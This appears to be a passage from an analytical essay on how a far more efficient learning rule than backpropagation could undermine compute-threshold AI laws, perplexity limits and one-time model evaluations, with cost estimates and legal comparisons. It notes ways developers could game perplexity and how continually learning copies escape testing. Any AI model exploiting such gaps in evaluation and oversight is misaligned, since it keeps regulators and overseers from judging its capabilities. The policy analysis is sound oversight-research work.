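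However, a learning rule is harder to check than a proof, which mathematicians can check line by line. Nobody can be sure how much data a rule saves at frontier scale without large training runs. Small tests can be badly misleading, so AI researchers might produce thousands of promising rules and still have to wait for the chips needed to test them.

Automated searches for learning rules are still at an early stage. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, from November 2026, first lists every way to multiply up to four local quantities, such as a layer's inputs, weights and outputs, into a single number. Each layer's loss is a weighted sum of these terms. An outer loop trains many small networks with the current rule, measures how well they do on the whole task, and adjusts how much each term counts. The outer loop itself uses backpropagation.

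In one experiment, the networks had three layers and had to classify handwritten digits from a single row of 28 pixels.

| How the network learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation in every layer | 71% |
| First layer fixed to the main patterns in the data, the rest trained by backpropagation | 68% |
| Discovered local rule | 67% |
| First layer left random, the rest trained by backpropagation | 63% |

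The discovered rule did slightly worse than a first layer that a Hebbian rule from the 1980s could have learned. It also became less accurate and less stable with a first layer twice as wide, which is a bad sign for scaling.

The search doesn't show that no better rule exists, though, because it missed backpropagation and could easily have missed something better too. When every layer had access to the whole network after it, the search could in principle have found backpropagation, but it didn't. It also did worse than when each layer had access only to the next one.

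Stronger AI researchers could raise the odds of a breakthrough. For a rough estimate, suppose research goes r times as fast from now on, so each year counts as r years in the Lindy formula. Since backpropagation has lasted 40 years, the chance of a replacement within five years rises from 11% to 38% if r is 5, and to 56% if r is 10. Nobody knows what r will be, and a shortage of chips for experiments would lower it. The same AI researchers would also improve backpropagation, so a new rule would have to beat a better version of it and would bring AGI forward by less.

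### What would developers have to rebuild?

Transformers took about five years to get from a research paper to ChatGPT. Alexander argues that most of this time was spent scaling up, which developers wouldn't have to repeat because they already have the data centres. A lab that believed in a new method could quickly train a brain-sized model with it. He doesn't expect labs to take that risk while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, he thinks they would spend a few months trying the ideas they already had.

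How much AI developers would have to rebuild depends on the rule. A rule that changed only how the weights are updated would leave the finished model's calculations the same, so the chips and software that run chatbots could stay as they are. The training software, which splits each model across many chips and keeps them all busy, would need more work because engineers have spent years optimising it for backpropagation.

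Suppose a new rule runs at a fraction u of backpropagation's speed on existing chips, measured in useful FLOP per second. It shortens training only if

u × k/c > 1

With k = 10 and c = 1, training takes half as long if u = 0.2 but twice as long if u = 0.05, even though the rule needs only a tenth as much compute. Engineers could probably raise u a good deal by rewriting software, as long as the rule still relied on the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do well. A rule that depended on sparse spikes might need new chips, which usually take years to design and manufacture. The discovered local rules could save energy because layers would exchange less information, but only on suitable hardware, which would have to be developed first.

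Developers would adopt a new learning rule faster if they could use it on the models they already have. Predictive coding's theoretical advantage over backpropagation was largest in already trained networks, so one test that would take little compute is to teach an existing language model a new skill, once with each rule. Behrouz and colleagues have converted Llama models to a new memory design and continued their training, which suggests that changing methods partway through training can work.

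Byrnes is doubtful about combining his proposed algorithm with language models. He thinks the important part is the cortex's learning method, and that AI developers already know about the brain's other useful tricks. He also thinks imitation would interfere with learning, because a system that learned to repeat a confusing sentence might never find out what it means, whereas a person would ask. The commenter replied that a new system could still learn from human text in some form, and that developers would want the early results this would bring. The commenter's view seems more likely if only the learning rule is new, since the rule could train the same transformer on the same text. Byrnes's objection is stronger if the new method also needs a different architecture and objective.

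Once a method works, other developers could copy it quickly. Byrnes expects the key research to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. If training takes as little compute as he thinks, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could build their own systems. A company that made the discovery in private would have a bigger lead, especially if the rule needed a lot of engineering to work at scale. But backpropagation's central step can be written on one line, and if a better rule is that short, a single employee could take it to a competitor.

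## What would happen to laws that use compute thresholds?

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Developers can estimate compute easily, and among models trained by backpropagation it is a rough guide to capability. If a new learning rule reached the same capability with far less compute, compute would be a less reliable guide, and some of the most capable models could fall below the legal thresholds.

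### Where the lines are

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and it adds heavier duties for such models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to the 10²⁵ threshold from that year's amendments.

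California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold, and amendments agreed at signing made it similar to California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Training compute above | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
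| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
| California | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report at release and report serious incidents; companies with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

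The US has no federal equivalent. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Federal testing of models before release is voluntary, and the government has not published a compute threshold for it.

The Commission chose compute because it combines a model's size and its number of training examples in one figure that even a small company can calculate, though the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability. A model with 1 billion weights reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, at the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token. A learning rule with a high data gain k would reduce the number of tokens but not the model's size, so training compute would fall even though the model would be just as capable.

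The guidelines let developers estimate compute from their hardware or from the model's architecture. A developer using a new learning rule could easily get the architecture-based estimate wrong. For predictive coding with 20 settling steps, the usual shortcut would understate compute 14-fold. The AI Act counts floating-point operations and California's law also counts integer operations, but an analog chip may perform neither. Under a literal reading of either law, a model trained on such a chip would have a compute count close to zero.

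### Which models would cross them?

A system that needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today exceeds every threshold. A new learning rule would multiply its training compute by c/k, as in the forecasts.

| New learning rule | Training compute | EU general-purpose (10²³) | EU systemic risk (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁶ | Over | Over | Over |
| k = 10, c = 100 | 2 × 10²⁷ | Over | Over | Over |
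| k = 10, c = 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Over | Over | Under |
| k = 1,000, c = 1 | 2 × 10²³ | Over | Under | Under |
| k = 10,000, c = 1 | 2 × 10²² | Under | Under | Under |

A learning rule that saves data by using more compute would push more models over the thresholds, including some that aren't very capable. In the EU, the provider of such a model can contest the systemic-risk label by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

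The thousandfold saving is the worrying case, but EU law could still apply to the model. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Similarly, under the guidelines, a model below 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

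Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria for designation, which begin with a model's number of parameters, data and compute. A brain-like model could look ordinary on all three, but it would be unusual in its ability to adapt and learn new tasks, which a later criterion covers.

So the EU mostly has the legal power it would need, but it might not have the information. A developer planning a large run knows in advance that it will cross the compute threshold, because it has to reserve the chips. Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation of this, along with the duty to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of knowing. A startup that trained one of the world's most capable models on a few dozen chips would get no such warning. It would have to recognise how capable the model was, or someone else would have to find out.

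California's and New York's laws have no comparable provision for covering a capable model trained with little compute. Their definitions start at 10²⁶ operations, so a twofold saving in compute would bring the system in the table down to that threshold.

### How many people could train one?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that if tens of thousands of groups around the world can train superintelligence, knowing where every giant data centre is and what it is running will help governments only slightly.

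In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs tens of millions of euros. If cost scales in proportion to compute, a 10²³ FLOP run would cost hundreds of thousands of euros, and a run of about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the amount implied by Byrnes's guess, would cost tens of thousands.

Even 10²³ FLOP is already within reach of many organisations. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and another 126 that might have been.

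The LessWrong post on the data gap reaches the opposite conclusion, that training will probably keep needing large amounts of compute, so compute governance should survive. It expresses much less confidence that running a trained system will need a lot of compute. Developers have good commercial reasons to make models small, so an AGI might fit on a consumer GPU once someone else had trained it, though it probably couldn't keep improving much on that hardware.

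Today's thresholds would fail in much of the wide range between these two positions. The post's lower limit is a thousand consumer GPUs, which at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Running a thousand GPUs for a year would still cost millions of euros, and a government that tracked chip sales might notice them. Compute governance that includes such tracking could therefore work for a while after the legal thresholds had become largely ineffective.

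Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made the best-known case for optimism in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They argue that better efficiency lets small developers reach a given capability more cheaply, but also lets the largest developers reach capabilities that nobody had before. The largest developers will therefore tend to discover new dangers first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

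Suppose a published rule makes training a thousand times more efficient, and the largest developers use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP while a small one uses 5 × 10²³. The rule raises the largest developers' effective compute to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the small developer's to 5 × 10²⁶. If some dangerous ability takes 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, the largest developers have it at once. The small developer needs 20 times as much effective compute as it has, which takes about 13 months to reach at a growth rate of 15-fold a year.

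But if the ability takes only 10²⁶ operations, the small developer also has it on the first day. The leaders would have found it earlier with the old method, so there would have been some warning. But any protection that relied on only the leaders being able to train such a model would disappear immediately. The argument also assumes that the leaders get the rule at least as early as anyone else. A small lab that found the rule and kept it secret might be the first to encounter a new danger, with nobody outside the lab watching.

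Sara Hooker raised a more basic objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the models that matter. A better learning rule would be an extreme case of this problem, but ordinary algorithmic progress is enough to cause it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train now will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it will take 10²³.

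### Moving the line

Article 51 of the EU AI Act instructs the Commission to amend the Act's compute thresholds when necessary, and names algorithmic improvements as a reason. Recital 111 adds that benchmarks for capability should supplement the compute threshold.

The Commission would use a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full new vote. After drafting and consultation, the European Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, which they could extend by another three, so the whole process could easily take most of a year. California would be slower. Its Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

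No single threshold would be right for both learning rules, which is a bigger problem than speed. If 10²⁵ FLOP is the appropriate threshold for backpropagation, the equivalent for a rule that is a thousand times as efficient is 10²². Lowering the threshold to 10²² for all models would extend systemic-risk duties to hundreds of ordinary ones, most of them far behind the frontier. Hooker's suggested threshold, which moves with the models released each year, handles steady growth in compute well but wouldn't help here, because an efficient learner would rank near the bottom by compute.

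A law could instead use effective compute, calculated by multiplying a developer's FLOP by k/c. But someone would have to measure k and c, which can both change with scale, and a company with a much better learning rule would have a strong incentive to keep them secret. The benchmarks that Article 51 allows the Commission to add look more promising, because they don't depend on how the model learned.

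### Testing capabilities instead

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how such tests can work. Developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. An evaluator might then ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

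Capability tests catch a dangerous model regardless of how much compute its training used. But they cost far more than adding up FLOP, and they can be run only after the model exists. A sensible law would probably keep a compute threshold as an early warning for large runs and use capability tests for everything the threshold misses. It would still miss a small developer who never tells anyone about the model.

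A model that learns quickly also needs a different kind of test. Suppose a model knows nothing about virology on the day of the test but could master a textbook overnight. Evaluators who tested only what it already knows would clear it. A better test would let the model study the relevant material first, for as long as a user could have it study, and then measure what it can do. Evaluators would have to choose how much study to allow, and that choice might decide the result for a good enough learner.

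### Rules for companies and limits on research

Another option is to regulate developers instead of individual models. A company that spends billions on AI research would have safety duties for everything it builds, so it couldn't avoid them by training more efficiently.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes something similar, but voluntary. It reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. People inside a company might hear about a new learning rule months before anyone trains a large model with it, which is earlier than any compute threshold could detect it.

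The effect of such rules would depend on which companies they cover. California already uses a revenue test to decide which developers must publish a safety framework, but only among those that have also used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A revenue test would miss a startup like Flapping Airplanes, which has plenty of money for research but no product. A test based on research spending might include it, but neither test would include a team of three researchers with a rented server.

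A government could reach those researchers only by limiting research itself. Byrnes thinks regulation of published research on toy models is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help the researchers who are looking for a replacement. Those researchers can say they dislike language models too, and many already describe their work in safety-sounding terms, such as "robustness" or "controllability".

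Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are more hopeful about a narrower version, which would limit frontier companies' research on pre-training algorithms as well as their training runs. That seems workable for a handful of large companies that let inspectors in, since those companies employ most of the people who can test an idea at scale. But it would do little about a discovery that needs only a few GPUs.

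### A limit on prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to measure the model instead of its training. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They would agree not to go below a set limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 on OpenAI's test data if the logarithm is natural.

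A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the wider case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

A perplexity threshold would handle better learning rules better than a FLOP threshold. If one company reaches a given perplexity with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another reaches it with 5 × 10²³, a limit set at that perplexity would apply to both. A METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

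Perplexity per token is hard to compare across companies because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each needing 120 bits to encode it. One splits the passage into 40 tokens, so it uses 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8. The other splits it into 60 tokens, so it uses 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Measuring bits per character on a shared set of text would fix this.

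A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Models also go through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

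Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters. It fits a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date, using 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The pattern might not hold once those companies put all their effort into the methods that the limit still allowed.

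Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. By Lorica's account, one drawback is that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Another is that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

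The second drawback is what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, a stock of unused discoveries. If a company found a rule with k/c = 1,000 while the limit was in force, it couldn't use the rule to go below the agreed perplexity. The whole thousandfold gain would become available at once if the limit ended or somebody stole the rule. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a delay is useful even if faster progress follows it, but they would like it much more if it came with limits on algorithmic research.

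### How would a person score?

People are worse than language models at predicting text. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token in passages from the internet, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. They could presumably still do a job, which the model could not.

An AI system that learned as a person does might therefore have a very high perplexity and still be able to run a company. A limit set at a perplexity of 2 would be far too low to stop it. Perplexity is also an awkward measure for limiting AI relative to people, because language models surpassed people on it years ago.

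Perplexity would work about as well as it does now if a new rule trained the same kind of network to predict the same text. It would be harder to use if the training objective changed. For example, a network that predicts its own internal summaries gives no probabilities for tokens. A tester could add a layer and train it to produce them, but the score would then depend partly on how well the tester trained that layer. Larsen and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for companies that switch from predicting the next token to another target, and say it may be unclear whether this counts as cheating.

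Developers could also cheat deliberately. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary English but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity. An assessment of a brain-like learner would have to rely almost entirely on these, and the most useful would probably be a test of how quickly the system learns something new.

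### What is one evaluation worth?

All these tests describe a model at one moment. If its weights keep changing after release, the results slowly stop applying to the system people are using.

The AI Act's rules for modified models don't cover this kind of change. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. By the earlier estimate, ten thousand copies learning on the job would use about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP a week. If the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the copies would need more than five years to reach a third of that. By then they would have gathered over 50,000 working years of experience, though much of it would overlap.

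A more efficient learning rule would widen the gap. With k/c = 1,000, a company could give a model as much new learning as 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of ordinary training would, many times the amount in its original training, and stay under the one-third limit.

The original developer can't test a systemic-risk model once and stop, because its duties under the AI Act cover the model's whole life, including changes after release. In California, a developer has to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version. That works well for a company that releases a new version every few months, but if a model changes slightly every day, no single day's change may look substantial, and the law doesn't set a numerical threshold for how much change counts.

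The obvious answer is to test again on a schedule. Suppose the copies together gain two working years of distinct experience each week, as in the earlier estimate, and merge what they learn at the end of the week. An annual test would leave about a century of new experience unexamined between tests, compared with two years if the developer tested at every merge. The developer could also keep the last version that passed and go back to it if the new one failed, which makes weekly merging safer than continuous learning.

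This stops working if every customer's copy keeps its own weights, because there are then ten thousand models to test. Suppose one copy in a thousand has learned something dangerous. Testing 100 copies at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 tests. Developers would do better to choose which copies to test based on what those copies have been learning from, or to monitor the copies as they work.

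An evaluation at release would still be useful because it would show what the system could do on its first day and, if it included a test of learning, roughly how fast that would change. A model that learns slowly might need testing once a year, while one that could learn a profession in a month would need something closer to the supervision a company gives a new employee.
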